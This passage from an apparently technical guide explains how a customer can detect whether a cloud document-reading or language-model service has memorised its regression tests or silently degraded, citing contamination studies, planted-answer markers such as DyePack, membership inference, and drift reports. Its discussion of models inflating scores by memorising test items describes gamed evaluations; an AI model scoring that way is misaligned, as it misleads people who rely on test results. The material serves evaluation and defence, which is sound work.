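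### Altered copies

A tester with black-box access can change a test case slightly and see whether the service still gets it right. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of the MATH problems failed almost completely once the wording or the numbers changed. The wholesaler could change the tax and total on the scan of invoice 217. A service that reads the page will return the new total. If it returns the old one, which no longer appears on the page, it has almost certainly memorised the invoice or stored the answer.

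Rotating or blurring invoice 217 leaves the correct total unchanged, so a service that recognises the document can still pass by returning the total it memorised. Changing the amounts prevents this, because the memorised total is then wrong.

Comparing each invoice with its own altered copy is also fairly precise. Suppose the service reads 384 originals and 364 altered copies correctly, with 26 invoices read correctly only in the original and 6 only in the altered copy. The difference is 5 points, with a margin of about 2.7 points. The margin for comparing the exposed and sealed groups is 3.4 points.

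The editing may have caused the difference. A pasted-in total could have slightly different edges or spacing, which might make the service misread it. The wholesaler could avoid this by making two edited versions of every invoice in January, using the same software, and choosing at random which one goes into the suite. The other would then be a sealed case, which the wholesaler could use only once.

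A related test removes information instead of changing it. The wholesaler could black out the date on invoice 217 and see whether the service reports it anyway. The date is a better choice than the total, which the service might calculate from the other amounts. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes a version researchers use for multiple-choice benchmarks, called TS-Guessing, in which the tester hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. A model that can do so has probably been trained on the question.

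There is no general figure for how often these tests succeed. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers on contamination, identified eight assumptions behind the detection methods, and found that six can fail. It left the assumptions behind altered copies and hidden details unverified because both depend on very specific conditions. The MATH models failed almost completely, but a service that already reads most invoices would show a much smaller drop, even if it had memorised every case in the suite.

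### Turning up the randomness

Language models usually have a temperature setting, which controls how randomly they choose each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. When the training data contained ten or fewer copies of the test set, scores fell by a factor of only about two.

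This probably happens because a single wrong token can spoil a memorised solution. At temperature 0, a model can recite a long solution perfectly as long as each correct token is the most probable one. At temperature 1, it sometimes picks a less probable token. A model that can work out the solution has many ways of wording it correctly, so one unusual word does less damage.

The method suits long answers much better than short ones. After training on 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens when the temperature rose to 1, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. An invoice date is only a few tokens long, so a model would probably still output a memorised date at a higher temperature. The factor of two for lightly contaminated models is also a weak basis for comparison, because those models solved hardly any problems at temperature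 0.

The tester needs a service that lets customers set the temperature, which a document-reading service may not allow. The tester also needs a baseline for the drop in scores, since a higher temperature can also hurt a model that hasn't overfit to the tests. Sealed cases would provide that baseline, but they would no longer be sealed once used.

Another method is to send the same prompt several times and treat nearly identical answers as a sign of memorisation. Fu and colleagues warn that this gives false alarms on multiple-choice questions, where answers can't vary much. It would also give false alarms on invoices, because a service that reads a total correctly should return the same total every time.

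### Guessing which cases a model trained on

Membership inference means guessing, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular example was in its training data. Most methods need grey-box access, because they look for text to which the model gives suspiciously high probabilities. One well-known method, Min-K% Prob, finds the tokens in a test case to which the model gives the lowest probabilities and averages their log probabilities. If even these tokens have fairly high probabilities, the model may have trained on that test case.

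Researchers usually report how accurately a method detects training data as an AUC, the probability that the method rates a random training example as more likely to be training data than a random example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Fu and colleagues tested three types of method on models whose training data they knew, using up to 1,000 random examples from inside the training data and up to 1,000 from outside it. The AUCs were close to 0.5 for text from the models' initial training, but for text from fine-tuning they ranged from 0.41 to 0.99, depending on the dataset and the method.

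The same team showed that a membership test can easily mislead when the examples from inside and outside the training data cover different subjects, because the result then depends mostly on which subject the model can predict better. If the wholesaler compared its old suite with new invoices from new suppliers, the test could suggest that the provider had trained on the suite when the old layouts were just simpler. Random division also protects against this.

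More elaborate detectors do better under favourable conditions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for programming benchmarks in *Keep Evaluation Fair*. They fine-tune a stand-in, called a shadow model, on part of a benchmark and record how its answers differ between problems it trained on and problems it didn't. A classifier then checks the suspect model's answers for the same differences, using token probabilities, similarity to the reference solution and whether the generated program passes its tests.

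The average AUC was between 0.89 and 0.95 when the shadow model and the suspected model were of the same type, and between 0.81 and 0.87 when they were of different types. Customers of a commercial service would normally have a shadow model of a different type. On StarCoder-3B, whose original training data Zhao and colleagues had first checked for leaks, the average was only 0.73. The detector also found more than 65% of the 108 test problems that other researchers had traced in the training data of a larger StarCoder model. In most of these experiments, however, the suspected model had trained on the leaked problems ten times, which is a lot of exposure.

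Half of the problems in the main experiments had leaked, which makes a detector's flags look more reliable than they would be for a suite with few leaked cases. With a mismatched shadow model, this detector caught roughly 75% of leaked cases and wrongly flagged roughly 25% of clean ones. At those rates, if 200 of the wholesaler's 400 invoices had leaked, three quarters of the flagged invoices would be real leaks. If only 40 had leaked, the detector would flag 30 of them along with 90 clean invoices, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

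A weak detector can still be useful for comparing whole groups. With 400 exposed and 400 sealed invoices, divided at random, the AUC should fall within about 0.04 of 0.5 in 95% of comparisons if the service treats both groups alike. An AUC of 0.56 would be almost useless for judging invoice 217 by itself, but it would be good evidence that the service treats the exposed group differently. The wholesaler would need token probabilities for this comparison, and a difference in probabilities doesn't necessarily mean a difference in scores.

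*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* describes another group test, which checks whether the model assigns a benchmark a higher probability in its published order than in shuffled orders. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should show no consistent difference. This test could work if the model was trained on the benchmark as a single file. But a nightly script sends each invoice as a separate request, and the provider would probably shuffle those requests before training, which would remove the evidence.

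Reinforcement learning makes detection even harder. Most detectors look for text that training has made more probable, but reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers and may leave no such trace. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing methods did about as well as guessing when test items leaked into this kind of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that even a short round of reinforcement learning on clean data made earlier leaks from supervised training harder to detect, while much of the inflated score remained.

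Tao and colleagues propose a different approach, called Self-Critique. The tester asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it its own solution and asks for a different one. At each token, the tester measures the model's entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token is almost certain. If the pattern of entropy is almost the same in both solutions, the model may be repeating a line of reasoning that training rewarded. On mathematics and logic problems, the method improved the AUC by up to 30% over earlier methods. It needs token probabilities and answers with several steps of reasoning, so it is poorly suited to answers that contain only a date and a total.

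### Planted answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks test sets so that training on them can be detected, much as banks hide dye among banknotes to make stolen money easy to recognise. Before publishing a benchmark, its makers add some questions that contain an unusual phrase and give them all the same answer, chosen at random and usually wrong. A model trained on the benchmark learns to give that answer whenever the phrase appears. One model gave it for 9.2% of the marked questions before training on the benchmark and for 97.5% after one pass.

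One phrase isn't enough. If there are ten possible answers, a clean model's favourite answer will match the planted one 10% of the time by luck, and with a single phrase this happened to two of the five clean models in one of the experiments. The makers therefore use several phrases and draw the planted answer for each one separately. With B phrases and K possible answers, the probability that a clean model matches at least m of them is

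Σ (from i = m to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. The formula holds however strange the model's habits are, because the planted answers were drawn at random and a clean model has had no contact with them. With eight phrases and ten possible answers, a clean model would match seven or more less than once in a million times.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on five models and three datasets and detected every contaminated model. The tester needs only black-box access, meaning the model's answers. But those models had trained directly on the marked questions and their planted answers, whereas the wholesaler's script sends scans without answers.

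To use the method, the wholesaler would have to submit planted answers as corrections. Doing this with real invoices would train a shared service to make mistakes, possibly for other customers too, and could breach the contract. With the provider's agreement, the wholesaler could use invented documents instead. Suppose the service also sorts invoices into ten spending categories. The wholesaler makes up eight suppliers whose names give no hint of what they sell, picks a category at random for each, and sends several invoices from each supplier, submitting the chosen category as the correction. After the next retraining, it sends new invoices from the same eight suppliers. If the service had learned nothing from the corrections, it would match four or more of the eight categories only about 0.5% of the time.

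Many matches would show that corrections had changed the service's answers, but not how much the suite's score was inflated. The wholesaler should send the new invoices from a separate account, in case the service is only looking up corrections stored under the old one. Finding few matches wouldn't rule out training on the corrections, because the provider might have used a sample of its log that left out the invented invoices, or trained on them too few times to change the service's answers.

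*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a way to mark test questions that leaves the answers correct. A language model rewords each question so that the wording follows a secret statistical pattern, and a model that trains on the questions picks up traces of that pattern. In tests with models of one billion parameters, the method detected leaks that had inflated accuracy on a set of school science questions by only 5%. A model that had not trained on the questions would have less than one chance in a thousand of giving so strong a signal. The method works for questions that a tester can reword, but rewording a supplier's invoice would make the test less like the documents that the wholesaler actually receives.

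## How to find losses in areas the tests do not cover

Suppose the wholesaler's suite covers kinds of invoice that make up 5% of the documents its staff send to the service. After an update, accuracy on those kinds rises by 6 percentage points and accuracy on all the others falls by 2. Overall accuracy changes by

0.05 × 6 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.6 points

while the nightly report shows a gain of 6. In a month with 10,000 invoices, the service reads 30 more correctly among the tested kinds and 190 fewer among the rest, so the clerks have 160 extra mistakes to correct. With changes of this size, the tested kinds would have to make up more than a quarter of the traffic for overall accuracy to rise along with the score.

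An untested area is a kind of input that users send but the regression suite does not contain. The exposure gap can't reveal a loss there, and even an average over everything outside the suite can hide it. The 2-point fall might come from a slight decline everywhere, or from a 19-point fall on one kind of document that makes up a tenth of all traffic, with no change elsewhere.

### What researchers have measured in live services

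In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same photographs to image-labelling services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, over two periods totalling 11 months. They used sets of 30, 1,650 and 5,000 images, and ran the two larger sets 22 times each, about every eight days. One unnamed service changed its top label for 16.19% of the 1,650 images and 5.85% of the 5,000. The providers did not tell developers about such changes. Two of the services also suddenly changed the capitalisation of their labels, which would break any script that compares text exactly.

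The team recorded whether a label changed, but not whether it was right. A service that switched from "animal" to "dog" would count as unstable even though its answer had improved.

Ma and colleagues, who had the correct answers, compared five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update and tested it with four prompts and two collections of text. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons (58.8%). The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on general web comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on GitHub discussions. A developer who tested only on web comments would have seen an improvement and missed the loss for users who sent GitHub discussions.

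The losses in the GitHub collection also clustered in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the collection but accounted for 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong. Losses seemed especially common where the toxicity concerned politics or was aimed at code, but these two patterns may be due to chance because the collection had only 74 toxic discussions.

The best-known study of this kind is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

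| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Passing a medical licensing exam's questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Writing code that works exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Answering research questions through LangChain, a software toolkit | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The two rows on code come from the same answers. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, so most of them failed when run directly, but the code itself was right more often than in March. Formatting probably also explains part of the rise in the last row. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't put it in the format that LangChain required.

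Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model may still be able to do something that it no longer does when given a particular prompt. They criticised the study's first version for testing only prime numbers and for not checking whether the code was correct once its formatting was removed. When they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They took this to mean that neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

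The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on that set, so that would not explain the March version's 84%, but the choice of composites may. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than nine in ten composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out all of those. The March version could probably recognise an easy composite such as 16,450 without being able to test a hard one.

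The distinction matters to a customer mainly because it determines the remedy. A few lines of code could strip the formatting from the June version's programs, but no such fix would help if the model could no longer write them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that software built on a model can break either way. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists three ways a silent update can hurt an application: lower accuracy, more refusals, and output that other software can't read. The wholesaler would learn more from a report that counted the three separately than from a single pass rate.

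More recent work monitors many services at once but checks only whether anything has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the log probabilities of each model's possible first tokens and looked for shifts in the averages, since individual values fluctuate even when the model stays the same. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. An hourly check of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 algebra questions. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

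A later method needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If δ is the difference between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the model prefers the first token to the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

When δ is 0, the model picks each of the two tokens half the time. If an update moves δ to 0.02, the probability of the favored token at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.5%, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 88%, so a few repeated requests could reveal the update. The method has been demonstrated on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

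These studies all show that services change, often without notice, but none shows a service drifting toward a test suite. Ma et al. and Chen et al. compared versions without asking what had gone into their training, and the monitoring methods can't distinguish retraining from a new graphics chip. An alarm for any change could still save the wholesaler money, because it could pay for a closer look only when the alarm went off. However, the two monitoring methods are for language models that return text, and a document-reading service may return only the invoice's values.

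### A decline without retraining

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the model. On August 5 the company started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

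Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too much on noisy tests. A nightly suite would have been unlikely to catch the decline in the early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. At that rate, about three of the wholesaler's 400 test cases would have reached a wrong server on a typical night. Even if the service had failed all three, the score would have fallen by less than a point.

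The rate of misrouting also varied widely with the platform customers used to reach Claude. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A team that tested through Google but served its users through Anthropic's own API could have passed every test while its users got bad responses, so tests should take the same route as real requests.

Anthropic's account shows that not every loss comes from training. If the wholesaler's credit notes suddenly come back with wrong totals, one of the provider's servers may be at fault. To check, the wholesaler could send the same few documents many times in an hour. A mixture of good and bad answers would suggest a serving fault, while a model that had lost a skill would tend to fail every time. The cause may also be on the customer's side. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*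 (2026) lists edited prompt templates and changes to a company's own reference documents among the reasons a system can pass its tests and later get worse.

### Sampling real traffic

The most direct way to find a loss is to check the service's answers on real work. Each month, a script picks a random sample of that month's invoices. A clerk types the correct values without seeing what the service returned, because it's easy to approve a plausible total that is wrong. The script then compares the clerk's values with the service's.

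For a service that retrains, this method has an advantage over the nightly suite because the wholesaler scores the answer the service gave when the invoice first arrived, before the service could have learned from it. The check also sends no extra requests. Each month's sample contains that month's mix of documents, so new layouts appear in it without anyone having to notice them and add a test.

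A random sample contains few examples of any rare case. If 2% of invoices are in a foreign currency, a random sample of 1,200 will contain about 24. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error on those 24 is about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be of much use.

Stratified sampling deals with this by drawing a fixed number from each kind of input. Suppose the wholesaler checks 400 ordinary invoices, 400 handwritten ones and 400 in foreign currencies. The margin for the foreign-currency group shrinks to about 4.5 points. To estimate overall accuracy, the wholesaler then has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

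| Kind of invoice | Share of traffic | Accuracy in the sample | Contribution to the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 95% | 85.5 points |
| Handwritten | 8% | 80% | 6.4 points |
| Foreign currency | 2% | 70% | 1.4 points |

The overall accuracy is 93.3%. Simply averaging all 1,200 results would give 81.7%, because the difficult invoices are far more common in the sample than in real life.

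The wholesaler should sort the invoices using information that doesn't come from the service, such as its own purchase records. If it used the service's reading of the currency, a euro invoice misread as pounds would go into the ordinary group, and the service would look more accurate on foreign-currency invoices than it was.

Ma and colleagues could locate the losses on GitHub because earlier researchers had labelled each toxic discussion with its cause and target. Most companies have no such labels for their requests. They can usually sort requests by customer, file type, language or length, but a loss that affects requests with some other feature in common, such as invoices with a stamp across the total, will be spread thinly over every group.

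### Comparing two versions case by case

A negative flip is an input that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between the number of negative flips and the number of errors the update fixed. Ma and colleagues found at least one negative flip in 87.9% of the updates they examined that improved overall accuracy.

The share of answers that changed between versions gives some idea of how many gains and losses cancel out in the average. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Let a be the share that went from right to wrong and b the share that went from wrong to right. Then a − b is 4.2% and a + b is at most 12.2%, so a is between 4.2% and 8.2%. The share of correct answers lost may therefore be almost twice the drop in accuracy.

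Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for judging deployed language-model systems, define a similar measure:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. The measure can detect, for example, an update that makes a service refuse more foreign invoices. As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect a wrong total that replaces a right one, since both count as answers. They therefore recommend also scoring correctness, and running each update against a fixed regression set and a fresh set of inputs. The wholesaler can detect both kinds of change by comparing the four values on each invoice.

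Some answers differ between runs of the same version, so it helps to measure this variation first. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The updates therefore accounted for most of the difference.

Clerks looking for negative flips can skip every invoice on which the two versions agree, as in the ease.ml/ci system. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026) go further in *RiskBlend* by sorting the inputs so that a reviewer sees the most likely negative flips first. Their score combines four signals, including how far the predicted probability moved between versions and how close the input is to known failures. They tested it on simulated updates to models that predict from tables of data. With hospital records, the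 average negative flip appeared about 8% of the way down the sorted list, compared with about halfway down in a random order. The methods they compared it with mostly used the new version alone, so much of this advantage probably comes from knowing which answers had changed. Reviewing the top of a sorted list can't show how common negative flips are overall, because the riskiest inputs are all there.

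To make a clean comparison, the wholesaler needs both versions at the same time. Pinned versions often allow this for a few months. After a silent replacement, the wholesaler can only resend old invoices and compare the new answers with the ones it saved. That may hide some losses, because the new version could have trained on those invoices when they first arrived and may read them better than others of the same kind.

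### Checks that need no correct answers

Metamorphic tests check whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either input. If the wholesaler crops a blank margin from a scanned invoice or slightly lowers its resolution, the supplier, date, tax and total should stay the same. If it changes the currency symbol from pounds to euros, the amounts should stay the same.

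The wholesaler can use these tests in untested areas because they don't require labelled documents. Suppose it sends 200 foreign-currency credit notes twice, once as they are and once with the margin cropped. The service gives different totals for 8 of them in spring and 24 in autumn. Each credit note has only one correct total, so at least one answer in every mismatched pair is wrong. That means at least 2% of the 400 answers were wrong in spring and at least 6% in autumn.

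The true error rate could be far higher. A service that misreads every credit note in the same way, such as by dropping the minus sign, will pass the cropping test. The edits must also be ones that shouldn't change the correct answer. If cropping removes a footnote indicating that the amounts are in thousands, a different total may be correct. Srinivasan and Raphael point out that someone who knows the domain has to design these relations, which takes time, though the wholesaler could reuse each one on any number of documents.

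Metamorphic tests are therefore better for signalling a possible loss than for measuring one. If the provider trains on the requests these tests send, the service may learn to treat the cropped and uncropped copies alike. Using new documents each time reduces that risk.

### What the labels cost

Suppose the wholesaler wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% in one area. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). If it takes separate samples from before and after the update, the number of labelled invoices it needs from each version is about

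n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. At a minute per invoice, the two samples would take a clerk about 23 hours.

Checking 20 areas costs more than 20 times as much. If nothing has changed and each area has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A common correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.02 and the requirement to about 1,300 invoices per version in each area. Smaller falls are much more expensive to detect:

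| Fall in accuracy | Labels per version, one area | Labels per version in each of 20 areas | Total for 20 areas and two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 370 | 15,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 1,300 | 52,000 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 7,300 | 290,000 |

The middle total would take one clerk about 22 weeks at 40 hours a week. Most customers could not afford to check every area for a fall of 2 points, as in the example at the start of this section.

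One way for the wholesaler to cut the bill is to start with a smaller check of 200 invoices per version in each area, without the correction, and expect about one false alarm in 20 areas. It then takes a new, larger sample only in the areas with an alarm. Reusing the first sample would carry over any bad luck that caused a false alarm. This approach will catch most falls of 10 points but miss many of 5.

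A company that uses the service can also save every scan along with the answer the service gave, and leave most of the older scans unlabelled. The stored answers won't change when the service retrains. If the answers for handwritten invoices look bad in June, a clerk can label a sample from January to find out whether they were already that bad then.

Running both versions on the same invoices saves the most labelling. Suppose an update breaks 8% of the answers in an area and repairs 3%, for a net fall of 5 points. The wholesaler would need about 340 invoices for the same 80% power, and the clerks would have to check only the 40 or so on which the versions disagreed. With separate samples, they would have to label about 1,360. The calculation depends on how many answers the update changes in each direction, which nobody knows beforehand, and the method requires access to both versions at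 once.

### Choosing areas by risk

Few customers can check every area, so they have to decide which losses would do the most harm. The number of documents of each type is a poor guide by itself. Suppose ordinary invoices make up 60% of 10,000 documents a month, and each error costs $2 of a clerk's time. A 2-point fall in accuracy on these invoices costs $240 a month. If credit notes make up only 1% of the documents but each error costs $100 to correct, a 10-point fall costs $1,000 a month.

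Abbas and colleagues argue for grouping test results by consequence as well as by frequency. They also argue that some harms shouldn't be summed with others. For those, an operator would set a maximum acceptable rate and refuse any version that exceeded it, however much that version reduced other harms. They suggest applying the limit within each affected group of people, because a system can meet it on average while failing one group much more often. Their paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiments, so it gives no evidence on how well people weigh harms or choose limits.

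How likely an area is to get worse also matters to the decision. Retraining is more likely to reduce performance on kinds of documents that are rare in the provider's training data, such as the December credit notes mentioned earlier. Past losses are another clue, although an area that failed last year may now be in the test suite and so be one of the safest.

A risk-based plan can only include areas that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's large set of release tests in April 2025 included none for sycophancy. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the labelling budget for a random sample, whatever the risk scores suggest. The sample won't measure a loss in a rare area, but a clerk who finds three misread customs forms in it may realise that customs forms need their own group. A random sample of 400 still has a 13% chance of containing no example of a kind that makes up 0.5% of the traffic,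 and it takes about 600 to reduce that chance to 5%.

Sampling also misses documents that never reach the service. If the service has become so bad at handwritten invoices that the clerks now type them in themselves, those invoices disappear from the traffic and the measured accuracy goes up. The wholesaler would have to ask its clerks which documents they have stopped sending.

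## How to supply, retire and protect test cases over time

A fixed suite is good at catching sudden breakage because it uses the same invoices every time. Suppose an overnight update makes the service stop reading 12 of the wholesaler's 400 test invoices correctly and start reading 2 others correctly. The score falls by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the loss probably extends beyond these invoices. If the wholesaler had sent a different 400 each night, the margin would be about 4 points and the same fall could easily be chance.

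The wholesaler needs both fixed and fresh invoices, for different purposes. Every run exposes the fixed invoices to the service again, while fresh ones can still be used to test how it handles documents it has never received. But a clerk has to label each fresh invoice, and two fresh sets will differ in difficulty by chance.

### A year's plan for the wholesaler

The plan starts with 5,200 old invoices that the service has never received, because any it has processed may already be in the provider's log. The wholesaler could use invoices from before it became a customer. A script shuffles the 5,200 invoices, puts 400 in a fixed core, and divides the other 4,800 into twelve sealed draws of 400.

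The wholesaler now runs the core, which is its regression suite, once a week. Once a month, on the same night as a core run, it also sends the service that month's sealed draw. Separately, it picks 400 of the month's real invoices at random and checks the answers the service gave when those invoices arrived. Comparing the results on the core and the sealed draw gives the exposure gap, and the traffic sample measures how the service performs on current work.

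The plan needs 10,000 labelled invoices a year. At a minute each, labelling them takes about 167 hours, or a little over four weeks of one clerk's time. The clerk can type each sealed draw in the month it is due. A smaller customer could take a sealed draw once a quarter, which would save 3,200 labels but could leave a problem undetected for three months.

| Result | Likely explanation | What the wholesaler does |
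|---|---|---|
| The core loses eight or more invoices between runs, and they fail again the next morning | An update or a faulty server broke something | Sends the affected kinds of invoice to clerks, returns to the old version if it can, and reports the fault |
| The core scores more than 3.4 points above the sealed draw, and a second draw agrees | The service has become fitted to the core | Stops using the core's score as a measure of accuracy, replaces the core early and runs it less often |
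| The core holds steady while the sealed draw and the traffic sample fall | The service has got worse, and exposure is hiding it on the core | Treats it as breakage |
| Only the traffic sample falls | New kinds of invoice have arrived | Labels more of them and adds them to the next pool |
| All three scores rise by similar amounts | The service has improved | Carries on |

The second draw in the table guards against false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each month, the chance of at least one in a year could be as high as 46%. A second draw doesn't help if the 400 core invoices happened to be easier than the rest of the pool from the start, because they would still be easier the next month. So the wholesaler should send January's sealed draw on the core's first night. Any gap that night can't come from exposure, so the wholesaler can use it as a baseline for later gaps.

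The core also detects regressions less reliably as it ages. A service that has memorised invoice 217 may still return the right total after an update has made it worse at reading similar invoices. A sudden fall in the score on an old core is still a reason to investigate, but a steady score is weaker evidence than it was in January that the service hasn't got worse.

### Moving and retiring cases

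By default, the wholesaler retires a sealed invoice from testing after one use, though staff can still try new settings on it. Every three months, the wholesaler randomly picks 100 of the 1,200 most recently used sealed invoices and moves them into the core. They replace the 100 invoices that have been there longest, so it takes a year to replace the whole core.

Jeremy Leader, a reader of Google's testing blog, made a similar suggestion in a comment under Icev's post in November 2008. To avoid testing against data that was several years old, he proposed keeping several sets of test data and replacing them at different times. Engineers could then check a new set against the results from several older ones before retiring the oldest.

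Replacing cases can change the score even when the service has not changed. If the service reads 97 of the 100 outgoing invoices correctly and 91 of the incoming ones, the core's score drops by 1.5 points on the day of the swap. Running both groups for a few weeks lets the wholesaler measure that drop and allow for it.

Leader was worried about old data, and his check could go wrong on a service that learns from its tests. If the service had memorised the older sets, it would score lower on a new set, which would then seem not to fit. An engineer might throw out the only set that gave an accurate result. A new set chosen at random from the same pool should therefore stay in the core even if its score is surprisingly low.

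Staggered replacement also helps test whether exposure is raising the score. By the end of the year, the core contains groups that the service has been receiving for about 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. If exposure is raising the score, the service should score higher on the older groups. With only 100 invoices in each group, this comparison is weak evidence, but it needs no extra labels.

Invoices that caused trouble in real work belong on a separate list from the core invoices. Suppose the service reads 380 of the 400 core invoices correctly, a score of 95%. If staff add 20 known failures to the core, the score drops to 90.5%, and when the provider fixes those 20 it returns to 95.2%. The rise of almost five points would come entirely from invoices chosen because they had failed. The wholesaler can still rerun the separate list to check that old faults haven't returned, but it should also try new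 invoices of the same kind, since the service may have learned the originals.

### Running the core less often

Running the core nightly takes 146,000 requests a year, while running it weekly takes 20,800. In the earlier example of a provider that trains each month on a random 1% of its log, weekly runs would put about 16 of the 400 invoices into the training data instead of 104. Switching to weekly runs makes no difference if the provider already removes duplicates. It also may not prevent overfitting, because four copies were enough to raise a model's multiple-choice accuracy considerably in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues.

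The disadvantage is that a fault that appears on Tuesday may go unnoticed until the following Monday. The wholesaler could instead split the core into seven groups of about 57 and send one group each night. Each invoice would still go out once a week, and a fault that broke everything would show up the next morning. However, one night's 57 invoices would be too few to reveal a fall of a few points.

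Another option is to run the core only after something has changed. A second reader of the 2008 post similarly advised testers to run the full set of learning tests only when the algorithm changes. A cloud customer has to detect the change from outside, preferably without sending any test cases.

The answers-only method from Chauvin and colleagues can do this for many language models. A check sends each of five very short prompts three times and compares the first words of the answers with those of earlier answers. The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8 of them. At that rate, an endpoint would change two or three times a year on average, so the core would run that often instead of 365 times.

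Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year. DailyBench, an earlier project that repeated a set of benchmarks on five services, stopped after 40 days because it was too expensive. In laboratory tests, the short-prompt method could usually distinguish a model from a copy with a single extra step of fine-tuning. The team's log-probability method can also detect a single step if the service returns the probabilities.

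Change detection saves little if the provider retrains every few hours, because the alarm would keep going off. It can also miss a fault that affects only some requests or some kinds of input, so the core should still run about once a month. For a document reader, the wholesaler could try this with a few hard-to-read scans from outside the suite, such as one with a character that the service could read as either 0 or O.

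### Where fresh cases come from

*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) lists the main ways researchers replace leaked test questions. They write new ones of the same kind, rewrite the old ones, or have a model generate questions as needed.

Good test questions can be expensive to write. According to *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, the 448 expert-written questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. The wholesaler can get test cases more easily because new invoices arrive every day and each takes a minute to label. To build next year's pool, a script could divert about 435 of its 10,000 monthly invoices at random before they reach the service. Clerks would enter these by hand, producing records the business needs anyway, and keep the scans sealed.

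Diverted invoices can still give misleading results if staff choose which ones to divert, because they may pick those that are easy to type. The mix of invoices also changes with the seasons, so a core from January and a sealed draw from December could differ for reasons unrelated to exposure. Shuffling the whole year's diverted invoices before dividing them avoids this seasonal difference.

Generating variants of old cases costs less. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* reports tests of 20 ways to do it, using ten language models and up to five benchmarks. The researchers first checked that the models showed no sign of having trained on the questions, and then deliberately trained them on the originals. They judged each method by two measures:

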